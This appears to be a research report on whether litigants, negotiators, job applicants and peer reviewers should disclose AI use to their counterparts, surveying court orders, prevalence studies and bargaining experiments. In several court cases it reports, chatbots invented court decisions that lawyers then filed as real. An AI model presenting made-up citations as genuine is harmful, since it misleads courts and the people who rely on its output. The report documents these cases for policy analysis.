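# Should parties to a contest be told when their counterpart used AI?

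## What counts as AI help in a contest, and who could be told?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have started using AI when they write court papers, prepare for negotiations, apply for jobs or review scientific papers. Each of these activities involves someone on the other side, such as an opposing litigant, a seller, a recruiter or the paper's author. Courts, employers, journals and conferences differ on whether the user must tell that person about the AI, and many have not addressed the question.

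The best-known cases come from court filings. A judge fined lawyers for Mike Lindell, MyPillow's chief executive, $3,000 each over briefs with citations that AI had invented, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). AI is harder to see in bargaining. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three people traded coloured chips online. At each turn, a player decided in private whether to act alone or use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

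One LLM may write a job applicant's cover letter and another may score it. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) paired eleven writing models with nine scoring models. In the worst pairing, about 8% of well-qualified candidates lost their place purely because of the model that wrote their letter. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the organisers forbade some peer reviewers to use LLMs and let others use them for limited purposes. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that some reviewers used LLMs even though they were forbidden to.

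### Opponents, evaluators and referees

In this report, a contest is an interaction in which parties with partly opposed interests seek a ruling, a deal, a job or an acceptance. A counterpart is the person or organisation on the other side. An opponent is a counterpart who wants a conflicting outcome, such as the other litigant or negotiator. An evaluator is a counterpart who judges the other party's work, such as an employer or a peer reviewer. A referee is someone neutral who runs or decides the contest.

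| Contest | Opponent | Evaluator | Referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | the other litigant | none | judge or arbitrator |
| Negotiation | the other negotiator | none | usually none |
| Job application | none in direct contact | employer | none |
| Peer review | none | reviewer | editor or programme chair |

The gaps in the table affect who receives a disclosure (a statement that AI was used, with or without details). A negotiator usually has no referee, so any disclosure goes directly to the opponent. A job applicant has rivals, but they never see the application, and a disclosure reaches only the employer.

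An employer who scores letters with an LLM could also tell the applicants, who otherwise wouldn't know. Referees use these tools too. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that over 60% of US federal judges in one study had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

Who receives a disclosure depends as much on procedure as on whom it is addressed to. In June 2023 Judge Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade ordered parties to name any generative AI program (one that produces new text or other content) they had used and to identify every passage drafted with its help. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, one of his worries was that confidential information might leak through the prompts. That worry is about the court's own business, but US litigants must serve their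 filings on the other parties, so opposing counsel also receives the list of passages and knows where to start looking for mistakes.

An author who discloses AI use on a journal's submission form tells the editorial office. Reviewers may learn of it only if the journal passes the disclosure on, and readers only if it appears in the published paper.

### From spelling correction to delegation

The most limited form of AI help is correcting spelling. More substantial help includes finding sources, rewording the user's sentences, and drafting whole passages. An AI system can go further and give strategic advice, such as which argument to lead with, how much to offer, and when to walk away. In all these cases a person still makes the decisions, and the general term is AI assistance. Delegation begins when a person lets an AI system make the decisions or conduct the exchange on their behalf.

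The chip-trading experiment covers the upper part of this scale. Zhu and colleagues gave players the same underlying model in three forms. An "Advisor" proposed a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. A "Coach" commented on a move the player had drafted. A "Delegate" made the moves itself. The Advisor and the Coach are assistance, and only the Delegate is delegation. The design draws on Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 framework, which runs from full human control to full machine autonomy. Players preferred to keep control, with 44% liking the Advisor best and 19% the Delegate.

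Rule-makers have trouble deciding which tools should count as AI. In 2023, Judge Michael Baylson of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ordered parties to disclose any use of "AI" in drafting, without limiting the order to generative tools. Ropes & Gray pointed out that this could cover the machine learning that lawyers had used for years to sort documents and search case law. The legal databases Lexis and Westlaw have used AI to order their search results for decades, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). A lawyer could therefore break such a rule without knowing it. The ICML organisers avoided this problem by exempting spelling checkers and web search from their ban.

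At the high end, the ICML policy for reviewers who could use LLMs allowed help with understanding a paper and polishing a review, but prohibited "delegation of judgement and critique". The organisers counted asking for a suggested outline, or for questions to put to the authors, as delegation. Under the definition above, both are assistance, because the reviewer still chooses what to send. The organisers' rule depended on the kind of task rather than on who makes the final decision, and reviewers found it hard to follow. In an anonymous survey that Kim and colleagues ran afterwards, 36.5% of the reviewers under this policy reported at least one prohibited use. Common reasons were workload and uncertainty about what was allowed.

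The amount of AI text is also a poor guide to how much the AI mattered. A chatbot may polish every sentence of a brief without changing the strength of the case, while one line of advice on the opening offer can change a price by thousands of dollars.

### Four kinds of rule

A ban forbids AI use outright. ICML prohibited all LLM use by reviewers in 2025 and kept the prohibition for some reviewers in 2026. A ban leaves the counterpart to assume that no AI was involved, and how reliable that assumption is depends on how well people comply.

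A disclosure rule lets people use AI but requires them to say so. In 2023, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes of the Northern District of Illinois told parties who used AI for research or drafting to name the tool and describe how they had used it. The reader of such a statement learns that the party used AI, but not whether anyone checked the result.

Certification, by contrast, is a signed statement that a person checked the work, and it may or may not reveal whether AI was used. In November 2023, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit proposed that lawyers certify either that they had used no AI in drafting or that a human had reviewed all AI-generated text for accuracy. Many lawyers objected that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and the court dropped the proposal in June 2024, according to UNC Law Library.

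Their objection is in effect an argument for the remaining kind of rule, which doesn't require disclosure but holds people responsible for errors as usual. Under such a rule, the counterpart learns about AI use only if something goes wrong. For example, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing vouches that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the claims. This applies whatever tool produced the text. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that New York's signing rule likewise binds every party, including litigants without a lawyer. It adds that the duty is hardest on those least able to meet it, and that there seems to be no research on whether litigants without a lawyer can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

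Real rules often combine these kinds. ICML's 2026 policy for reviewers permitted to use AI allowed it for some tasks, banned it for others, and made the reviewers fully responsible for everything in their reviews.

### How the question arose in 2023

The lawsuit that prompted the court rules was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in federal court in Manhattan. In March 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented when one of them used it for research. The airline's lawyers had not been told about the AI use, but they looked up the citations, could not find the decisions, and told the judge. In June, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the passenger's two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

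On 30 May 2023, with the Mata affair already in the news, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first standing order on AI. A standing order applies to every case before the judge who issues it. Starr's required lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify whether generative AI would draft any part of their filings, and to promise that a human would verify whatever it drafted. According to Ropes & Gray, he reasoned that these systems make things up and lack the sense of duty and honour that binds a lawyer. Judges Baylson, Fuentes and Vaden issued their own orders within ten days. By November 2025, hundreds of state and federal judges had issued or amended rules on AI, according to National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

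Scientific journals had adopted rules on AI some months earlier, for a different reason. After a few papers listed ChatGPT as a co-author, *Nature* announced in January 2023 that it would not accept an AI tool as an author, because software cannot take responsibility for the work, as an author must. It asked researchers who used such tools to say so in the paper. *Science* went further that month and barred AI-generated text, then switched to a disclosure rule in November.

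The judges wanted reliable citations and the journals wanted a person to hold responsible; neither group set out to help an opponent.

### How common AI use is

Most measurements of AI use in court filings, applications and scientific papers come from detectors, programs that estimate from the text alone whether AI wrote it. Detectors can detect drafting and heavy rewording by AI, but not advice from it. They also make errors, so it matters how each researcher checked them.

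Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, randomly selected 200 federal civil complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through a detector called Pangram. It flagged AI-generated text in 1% of the complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. With 200 documents a year, the 18% figure could be off by about five points either way. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detection software is "a suspect research method". Shah and Levy can answer this fairly well, because the detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The response also wrongly describes the sample as self-represented filings. The sample includes parties with and without lawyers, and leans towards those with lawyers because lawyers, journalists and researchers upload most of the documents in the archive it comes from.

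Self-represented litigants probably use AI more. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of self-represented plaintiffs in the federal courts, puts the AI-flagged share at 13.9% of complaints not written on standard forms, after subtracting the rate flagged before generative AI. Shah and Levy's figure for all their complaints from 2023 on is 8.2%, though the two methods differ too much for a close comparison. Lawyers report far higher rates of AI use. In a State Bar of Texas survey (2026), 62% of attorneys said they used AI, up from 30% in 2024. The most common use was legal research, which may leave no trace in a filing.

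The best source for peer review is the ICML survey, with 1,486 respondents. Of the reviewers allowed to use LLMs, 91.5% said they had done so, as did 22.5% of those banned from using them. The second figure is probably too low, because answering was voluntary and the survey left out people the organisers had caught. Kim and colleagues also ran the AI detector Pangram on 500 reviews by people they had randomly assigned to the ban, and it classed only 48.2% as fully human-written. Pangram also makes mistakes, so the true rate of forbidden use is uncertain, but it is not small.

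Authors use AI as well. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that by March 2025 a detector flagged 11.2% of the medical articles studied, and that few of the flagged articles included the acknowledgement that the journal's policy called for.

The strongest recent figure on applications comes from university admissions. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the AI detector GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay probably written mainly by AI, although every applicant had signed a statement that they had not used it. The detector flagged almost nothing from before ChatGPT.

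Evidence on jobs is thinner. In *Prevalence of AI-Assisted Personal Statement Writing in Adult Reconstruction Fellowship Applications*, Stern, Fernandez-Perez and colleagues (2026) ran GPTZero on 421 personal statements for a surgical training post at one institution. The average AI score rose from 0.4% in 2021–2022 to 15.1% in 2024–2025. In a May 2026 poll by SurveyMonkey (2026), 31% of students said they used AI on cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) gives an exact count from the records of the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, where workers wrote 16.8% of cover letters with the site's built-in AI tool. But that tool dates from April 2023, and the count misses anyone who pasted in AI text from elsewhere.

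Figures on AI use are weakest for negotiation. The chip-trading experiment doesn't show how often people use AI in everyday negotiations, because the experimenters gave it to every player. In a June 2026 Harris Poll of 2,131 US adults, described by Allwork.Space (2026), one in three respondents had asked AI about their salary, a raise, a bonus or how to negotiate, HR Dive reports. Harris ran the poll with Ruth AI, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. The poll counts people who had ever asked, so it doesn't show how many negotiations involved AI. In a YouGov poll, 28% of Americans and 52% of daily AI users said they would definitely or probably let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, but how many have done so is unknown. If a buyer gets a counter-offer from a chatbot and reads it out over the phone, there is no text for a detector to examine.

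## Why might the other side be owed this information, or not?

A seller who later finds out that a chatbot supplied the buyer's counter-offer may feel that the buyer should have said so. The main reasons for disclosure are fairness, consent, honesty and the need to warn the other side about possible errors. The main reasons against it are privacy, stigma and how little the information would help the other side. How much each reason matters depends on the purpose of the contest, so it can be right to expect disclosure in a job application but not for the same use of AI in a negotiation.

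### Reasons for telling

According to the fairness argument, a contest should not depend on which side has better resources. On this view, the side using AI should disclose it, because AI is a resource and an opponent who doesn't know about it can't match it or ask the referee for more time. The Civil Justice Council applied this reasoning to expert witnesses in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report on court rules in England and Wales, warning that undisclosed AI use could undermine "the level playing field between experts".

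Disclosure alone doesn't equalise a contest, though. An opponent can use a chatbot, often for free, without knowing whether the other side has one. Contests also allow much larger inequalities, such as a company with twenty lawyers suing a person with none. If only AI help had to be disclosed, that person would have to disclose using a chatbot, while the company wouldn't have to disclose the help of its lawyers.

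Disclosure can also alert readers to possible mistakes. AI systems sometimes invent facts and court decisions, and readers who know AI was used are more likely to check for such errors and catch them before they do more damage. On this argument, users should tell anyone who will rely on the text that they used AI. Oscar Brownfield, who represented himself in a federal court in Oklahoma, used AI for a motion accusing his employer's lawyers of knowingly filing false claims. The lawyers revealed that the motion cited fictitious cases and asked for $7,000 to cover their time and resources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). The magistrate judge fined Brownfield $500.

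But careful lawyers look up an opponent's citations anyway, and a statement that AI helped doesn't show which sentence is wrong. It helps more if the person filing checks the text first. The Civil Justice Council proposed that lawyers' written arguments need no AI statement as long as a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. A warning is most useful when no professional is accountable for the text, as with self-represented litigants. The Council thought a declaration from them might at least alert the court to possible errors, though some would ignore the requirement, and it reached no conclusion.

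The consent argument concerns the counterpart's own material. Someone who shares a confidential document for one purpose keeps a say in who else receives it, and pasting it into an outside model gives it to a company that may store it or train on it. The counterpart can't consent to this without knowing about it, so the user has to ask first. ICML based its 2026 policy partly on this idea. Authors chose whether reviewers could use LLMs on their papers, and reviewers with permission could use only tools that limit data retention and don't train on what users enter. Reviewers who demanded an LLM-free review of their own paper had to be willing to review without LLMs too.

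The ICML policy also suggests a reply, that permission can replace disclosure. Authors never learned which rule a particular reviewer was following, but the policy still promised protection to authors who refused LLMs. The argument is also about where data goes rather than AI as such, so it has little force against a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer, and none where the document is already public, as most court briefs are.

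Finally, some contests treat a piece of work as evidence of a person's ability. Submitting it under one's own name then implies that it shows one's own ability. If a chatbot did much of the work, the evaluator will believe something false and act on it, so honesty requires disclosing the help. This argument is weaker when readers don't take a name as a sign of authorship. Few people assume that a chief executive wrote their own speech, and as AI help becomes normal, a name on a cover letter will imply less about who chose the words. An evaluator can remove the doubt with a clear rule. The applicants to the public policy programme who signed a statement that they had used no AI could not argue that the reader should have expected AI help.

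### Reasons against telling

People prepare better when their opponent can't watch them do it. Prompts and discarded drafts show which arguments a person considered weak, and seeing them would reveal that person's strategy, so the opponent has no claim to them. US law accepts the general point by protecting work product, the material a party prepares for litigation. In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), the Supreme Court case behind the modern rule, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that lawyers should not work "on wits borrowed from the adversary". The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law's *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* describes how courts now disagree about applying this protection to chatbot conversations. In February 2026 a federal court in Michigan treated ChatGPT as a drafting tool and protected the conversations of Sohyon Warner, who was suing her former employer without a lawyer.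 The same month, a federal court in New York treated Claude as a third party and refused to protect a defendant's conversations with it.

Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold the details of AI use than to withhold the fact of it. Saying "I used a chatbot to draft this" reveals almost nothing about strategy, but marking every AI-drafted passage, as Judge Vaden's order requires, reveals more. Privacy is also a weaker reason not to tell a referee in confidence than not to tell an opponent.

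The stigma argument is that if readers think less of a text once they know AI helped with it, a disclosure rule does the most harm to people who can't easily do without the help. These include people writing in a second language, some disabled people and litigants who can't afford a lawyer. A dyslexic applicant who explains why they used AI also has to reveal their dyslexia. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Zhong, a self-represented litigant who speaks English as a second language, called AI "a game changer". Shah and Levy found that the self-represented share of non-prisoner federal civil cases rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year.

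Rule-makers can partly answer this objection with exemptions. The Civil Justice Council would exempt spelling correction, transcription and accessibility software, though that wouldn't help someone who needs a chatbot to draft the whole argument. A stronger reply is that thinking less of AI-assisted work isn't always prejudice. An employer who needs someone to write good English without help has good reason to give an AI-written letter less weight. The objection is strongest when AI helps someone overcome an obstacle unrelated to what the evaluator is judging.

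A disclosure matters only if it changes what the reader believes. Once nearly everyone uses AI, disclosing it will mostly confirm what the reader already assumed, so it may not be worth the effort. The Civil Justice Council expects it will soon be hard even to tell when a lawyer has used AI, because ordinary legal software increasingly includes it.

The premise that everyone uses AI isn't yet true everywhere. Most of the complaints that Shah and Levy sampled from early 2026 showed no sign of AI drafting. Even if everyone did use AI, some disclosures would still be informative, because using it to fix commas is very different from using it to choose arguments. A statement that someone did not use AI would become more informative as use spreads.

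### Is AI just another helper?

People in contests have always had help, and much of it stays hidden. The closest precedent is a long US dispute over lawyers who secretly write court papers for self-represented litigants. Courts read these litigants' papers leniently because they have no lawyer. In *Duran v. Carris* (2001), which Prison Legal News reprints with *Attorney Ghost Writing Must Be Disclosed*, Arthur Duran's opponents complained that his former lawyer, Harry Snow, had ghostwritten his appeal brief. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called this a misrepresentation by both men, because Duran had gained leniency he wasn't entitled to and Snow had escaped responsibility for his work. The court admonished Snow and required any lawyer who ghostwrites a brief to sign it.

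The American Bar Association's *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007), known as Formal Opinion 07-446, held that lawyers need not disclose their help to litigants who represent themselves unless a law or court rule requires it. The association's ethics committee reasoned that if the lawyer's work is good, the judge will notice and have no need to be lenient, and if it is bad, the litigant gains nothing. The committee therefore considered the help immaterial to the merits.

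In *Ghosting* (2018), Goldschmidt studied 179 court opinions and found that nearly all the federal courts that had expressed a view still opposed ghostwriting. State rules were more relaxed, with seventeen states and the District of Columbia allowing the lawyer to stay anonymous and nine states requiring the lawyer's name. Goldschmidt, whose earlier work the ABA committee had relied on, argued that ghostwriting levels the playing field and saves time by making claims clearer. The exception among the federal courts was the Second Circuit, which reprimanded a lawyer in *In re Fengling Liu* (2011) for neglecting clients but not for ghostwriting, because it had no rule against the practice and she had been trying to meet a filing deadline. The court also noted that a hidden lawyer may have a connection to the judge that should disqualify one of them, a problem the ethics opinions had missed.

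Only some of this carries over to AI. A chatbot has no licence to lose, so naming it gives the court nobody new to hold responsible. A litigant who uses one still has no lawyer, which makes the leniency easier to justify than it was for Duran. But the ABA's claim that a reader can judge the quality of a filing from its text is less convincing for AI, because a chatbot can write a polished paragraph around a case that doesn't exist. A judge might reasonably want to know that a litigant used AI, even if a human ghostwriter's help could go undisclosed.

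No general rule makes a US litigant announce larger forms of help, such as how many lawyers worked on a brief or whether a consultant studied the jury. During litigation over accounting fraud at the company Cendant, Phil McGraw, the television psychologist known as Dr. Phil, helped a former Ernst & Young auditor prepare for questioning. Cendant's lawyers asked the auditor what McGraw had told him. Chief Judge Scirica (2003), in *In re Cendant Corporation Securities Litigation*, held that work-product protection covered the advice. The Jury Expert (2010) explains that it did not cover the fact that a consultant had helped. Cendant could ask whether the two had met, when, for how long and for what purpose. Under the same approach to AI, a litigant could say nothing about using it until asked, and would then have to answer truthfully about whether they had used it, but could keep the conversation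 private.

### Silence, half-truths and false answers

Suppose a negotiator presents figures that a chatbot worked out. She can say nothing about where they came from. She can say "I spent all weekend on these", which is true because she spent it reading them. Or she can say no when the other side asks whether she used AI.

Legal ethics treats silence differently from a false statement. Under the official commentary on the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer relevant facts to an opponent, but a partly true but misleading statement can amount to a false one. The American Bar Association relied on a similar distinction in its ghostwriting opinion. A lawyer who stays silent about helping a client has made no statement, but if the client says that no lawyer helped, that statement is false and the lawyer may share the blame. The North Carolina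 State Bar adds that silence breaches the duty of honesty when a law or court order requires disclosure.

Even when no rule requires disclosure, silence can mislead if the listener relies on an assumption and the speaker knows it. The New York City Bar took this view of ghostwriting in 1987, according to the New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Ethics of Ghost Lawyering*. It reasoned that judges make extra efforts to protect people who seem to have no lawyer, so active and substantial hidden help could deceive both the court and the opponent.

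Half-truths are harder to judge. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true but misleading answer under oath was not perjury, since the questioner could have asked again. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argued in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading someone is usually no better morally than lying. The two positions are compatible because the court's reasoning depends on the chance to ask a follow-up question, which an employer reading an application form does not have.

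Another defence of concealment is that the other side agreed to a contest in which bluffing is expected. Albert Carr's 1968 article *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* compared business to poker, where a bluff isn't considered a lie because everyone expects it. Arthur Applbaum replied to arguments of this kind in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), arguing that playing a role in an adversarial system doesn't by itself permit deception that would otherwise be wrong. Carr's comparison suits two experienced buyers who each assume the other has software, but it suits a first-time home seller badly. Even in poker, a player can refuse to show their cards, and a negotiator who wants privacy can decline to say whether they used AI instead of giving a false answer.

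### What the contest is for

Chess shows how much depends on the contest's purpose. At the board, *Article 11* of the international chess federation's (FIDE's) laws forbids players to use notes or advice, and a player caught carrying an unapproved electronic device normally loses the game. In correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move, the ICCF (2026) permits them to consult chess engines as long as they decide their own moves. In individual events it forbids them to discuss a current game with another person. Treating the engine as "just another helper" can't explain these rules, since they allow the engine but ban human advisers, who play worse. Unlike the board game, which measures what a player can do alone, correspondence chess measures how well a player works with an engine. ICCF players don't have to disclose engine use to their opponents, who already know from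 the rules to expect it.

Other contests measure a person's skill, test the merits of a claim, or divide gains between the parties. Suppose a freelance copywriter, working in her second language, has a chatbot write a letter explaining why a client still owes her $4,000 for a brochure. She reads it, agrees with it and signs it.

If she later sends the page to an employer as a writing sample, the employer will treat it as evidence of her skill. The honesty argument then applies in full, and she should say that a chatbot wrote it. The stigma argument is weak here because writing is the job. It would be stronger if she were applying to be an illustrator and had used the chatbot only to polish her cover letter. An employer whose copywriters all work with chatbots may prefer to see what she can do with one, and can say so in advance.

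If she files the page in court, the judge has to decide from the contract and the emails whether she delivered the brochure and what the client agreed to pay, whoever wrote the letter. She needs to check the facts and any law it cites, but the client's defence doesn't depend on knowing about the chatbot. Her account of a phone call with the client is different because the judge needs her own memory of it, and a chatbot might make her sound more certain than she is. The Civil Justice Council proposed a similar distinction for cases with lawyers. The lawyers would have to declare that AI had not generated, strengthened or rephrased a trial witness's evidence, but they wouldn't need to make a statement about AI use in their own arguments.

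If she sends the page to the client to open settlement talks, they are dividing money, and neither has to reveal the lowest sum they would accept or who advised them. She can keep quiet about the chatbot, even though the client might like to know about it because cheap help makes it easier for her to sue. The client would also like to know her bank balance, and she doesn't have to reveal that either. But she can't claim that a lawyer wrote the letter, or deny using AI if the client asks. And if she pasted the client's confidential launch plans into the chatbot to get a better letter, the client has a complaint about consent in all three contests.

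## What happens in a negotiation when one side learns the other used AI?

The copywriter who doesn't disclose that she used a chatbot may be protecting her price as well as her privacy. In most of the relevant experiments, people offered less when they believed AI was making their opponent's decisions. But the copywriter made her own decisions and only had help with a letter. Researchers have rarely tested how opponents react to that kind of help, and few laws cover it.

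### When AI decides for the other person

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, with 3,552 people in the United Kingdom. Of these, 2,905 played five short games in pairs for real money. The other 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 units of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In the trust game, a player can send 2 units to a partner, the experimenters triple them, and the partner decides how much to return. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the stag hunt, cooperating pays best, but only if the partner cooperates too. In the coordination game, players earn more when they both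 pick the same planet from a list of five.

One player in each pair had ChatGPT's support. In some pairs, ChatGPT took over that player's decision at random half the time. In others, the player chose whether to delegate. Partners in both groups gave two answers, one to use if ChatGPT was deciding and one to use if the person was. In another group, players could delegate secretly, and their partners gave a single answer without knowing who was deciding. ChatGPT's winnings went to the person it replaced, so a partner who offered it less left that person with less money.

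| Partner's behaviour | When a person decided | When ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer in the ultimatum game (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Share who sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Average amount returned in the trust game (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Share who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Share who cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Share who picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

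Partners who didn't know whether a person or an AI was deciding behaved as if they faced a person. Dvorak and colleagues combined all the decisions into an index of how far each player's choices raised payoffs. The index was 0.63 when partners knew the other player had delegated to AI, and 0.71 when they knew the other player had decided for themselves. It was also 0.71 when delegation was secret. Disclosure hurt the delegators without helping those who decided for themselves. The uninformed partners behaved this way even though they expected others to delegate, as they reported in a questionnaire afterwards.

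Players delegated 38% of their decisions when the partner would know and 41% when the partner wouldn't. Some probably delegated less because they foresaw the worse treatment, but the difference is small, and most people who wanted to delegate did so even when the partner would know.

The partners' wariness was only partly justified. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and it made higher ultimatum offers than people did. But it returned little in the trust game and was bad at guessing which planet people tended to pick. Judges who saw only the decisions could not pick out ChatGPT's in four of the five games. When they also read the reasons given, they did better than chance in four games, because ChatGPT's reasons sounded more technical.

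The design may exaggerate the penalty. Partners chose how to respond to a person and to ChatGPT side by side, which encourages them to treat the two differently. They also got no feedback between games, so they couldn't learn that ChatGPT usually cooperated. The experiment used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023.

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) used a newer model and let people bargain repeatedly. At the University of Osaka, 78 participants played ten rounds, dividing 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4. Player 1 made an offer, player 2 could reject it and make a counteroffer, and player 1 could reject that and make a final offer. Each delay cut the value of player 1's points by 40% and player 2's by 60%.

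If both players cared only about money, player 1 would open by offering 16 of the 100 points, and player 2 would accept. Player 1 could demand all 100 points in the last stage, which would be worth 60 to them one stage earlier. Player 2 would therefore have to offer 60 in the second stage and keep 40, which the delay would make worth only 16 to them at the start. Almost nobody opened with an offer of 16, even to the AI. The average opening offer was 41.7 points to a person and 38.2 to the AI. Participants proposed an even split in 27 of 130 openings to a person and 9 of 130 to the AI.

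Another group knew that their pay might depend on what an AI agent earned against someone else, which implied that any points they gave the AI could go to another participant. They still opened at 38.3 points on average, but they accepted 97.6% of the AI's opening offers below 50 points, compared with 86.0% when the AI's points were worth nothing to anyone. Rejecting a low offer punishes the proposer, and these participants seem to have held back when the punishment might fall on a human. However, each group had only 26 people, and the experimenters never told them outright that someone else could benefit.

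### When only the label differs

ChatGPT and the Osaka agent behaved differently from people, so their opponents had some reason to treat them differently. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) removed that reason in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. All 2,234 players in their analysis were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. Players saw their two opponents' labels but didn't know their own.

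Each group of three had two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost value every second. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. The groups stayed together for ten rounds.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled human. Players labelled AI were included in the final deal less often (83.5% of rounds, against 88.2%), but this explains less than a third of the gap. The rest came from worse terms, and players labelled AI earned less even when all three players joined the same deal. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds.

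The unequal treatment began with the first proposal. Players labelled human who faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI offered the supposed human an average of 3.3 points and the supposed AI 2.4. Players who were themselves labelled AI did much the same, since they believed they were playing as humans.

The researchers had expected the gap to be smaller when the instructions described the AI players as delegates acting for people rather than as independent agents. It was £0.148 per round for delegates and £0.160 for independent agents. The data don't quite rule out a modest benefit from the delegate description, but a user shouldn't count on getting a fair share by saying the AI is only acting for them.

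Groups in which everyone had the AI label earned £0.768 per round, slightly less than the £0.805 earned by all-human groups. The label mainly reduced people's earnings relative to rivals without it. If every negotiator disclosed the same use of AI, much of the penalty might disappear.

That would also help explain why the penalty varies so much between experiments. Ultimatum offers in the British experiment were about 6% lower when ChatGPT was deciding, and opening offers in Osaka were about 8% lower. In the three-player game, people labelled human cut their first offer by 28% when they could compare an AI with a human. With two players, the only way to disfavour the AI is to keep more and risk a refusal, whereas with three, a player can favour the human and still have a majority. The games differ in other ways too, so this is a guess, but it suggests that a buyer who discloses AI use risks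 more when the seller has other buyers.

Not every study finds this penalty. In *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, Jahan and Mell (2025) told some participants they were bargaining with a person and others that it was an AI. The opponent followed the same script in both cases. The two groups did not differ significantly in their scores or in how often they lied, although those told they faced a person felt more engaged. With 82 participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the size found in Osaka.

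### AI advice behind a human negotiator

Whether opponents also punish AI advice is a separate question, and it covers more of what people now do with chatbots.

The advice may help negotiators a lot. *AI meets Negotiation Expertise* summarises an experiment in which 120 experienced negotiators worked through complex business deals. Buyers with an LLM did 48.2% better than opponents without one, and sellers with an LLM did 40.6% better. When both sides had one, their joint gains were 84.4% higher than when neither did. These results need replication because the effects are very large for a preparation tool and published summaries of the experiment disagree about whether the parties shared more information or less.

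Undisclosed AI use can even leave the other side better off. In the chip-trading games that Zhu and colleagues ran with the Delegate, players who made their own moves gained 21.6% more than they otherwise would have, because the AI proposed trades that benefited both sides. However, everyone in these games had access to the same tool, and the gain for groups as a whole was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing several tools.

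Only one set of experiments comes close to revealing AI coaching to the other side. In *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation*, Bahmani (2026) had business students negotiate in pairs over Zoom, one acting for a chip start-up and the other for a phone manufacturer. The students could score up to 160 points. Before they began, some of them heard, supposedly through a mutual friend, that their opponent had trained with AI bots and might have AI coaching available. None of the opponents had actually trained with bots or had AI coaching.

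Learning that the other side had used AI made no overall difference to students' scores. Women who were told averaged 94, against 112 for women who weren't, while men averaged 109 if told and 105 if not. Bahmani had predicted that being told would hurt women and motivate men, because negotiation is stereotyped as a male activity. But only 32 of the 115 students in the analysis were women, and the difference between the two groups of women barely reached statistical significance.

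A second experiment, with 290 working adults, again found no overall effect. Women scored 84 if they heard about the AI and 91 if they didn't, while men scored 93 and 87. Neither difference was significant on its own. The evidence that men and women reacted differently was stronger, although the dissertation's text and table give different figures. Neither experiment supported Bahmani's explanation that the news made women fear confirming a stereotype and men fear losing status.

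In the second experiment, Bahmani used a ChatGPT bot to keep the opponents consistent and told participants that it was a person. Afterwards, he asked them how much they had doubted this by the end, and the average answer was 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Many people in both groups may therefore have thought they were facing AI, whatever they had heard about coaching.

Participants who heard that their opponent had used AI also read material on how AI improves negotiators' preparation and predicts their opponents' concessions, so they were reacting to promotional claims about AI as well as to a fact about the opponent. They learned that fact from gossip, and an opponent who volunteers it might or might not get some credit for candour. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that, outside bargaining, even frequent AI users trusted people less after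 those people admitted using it.

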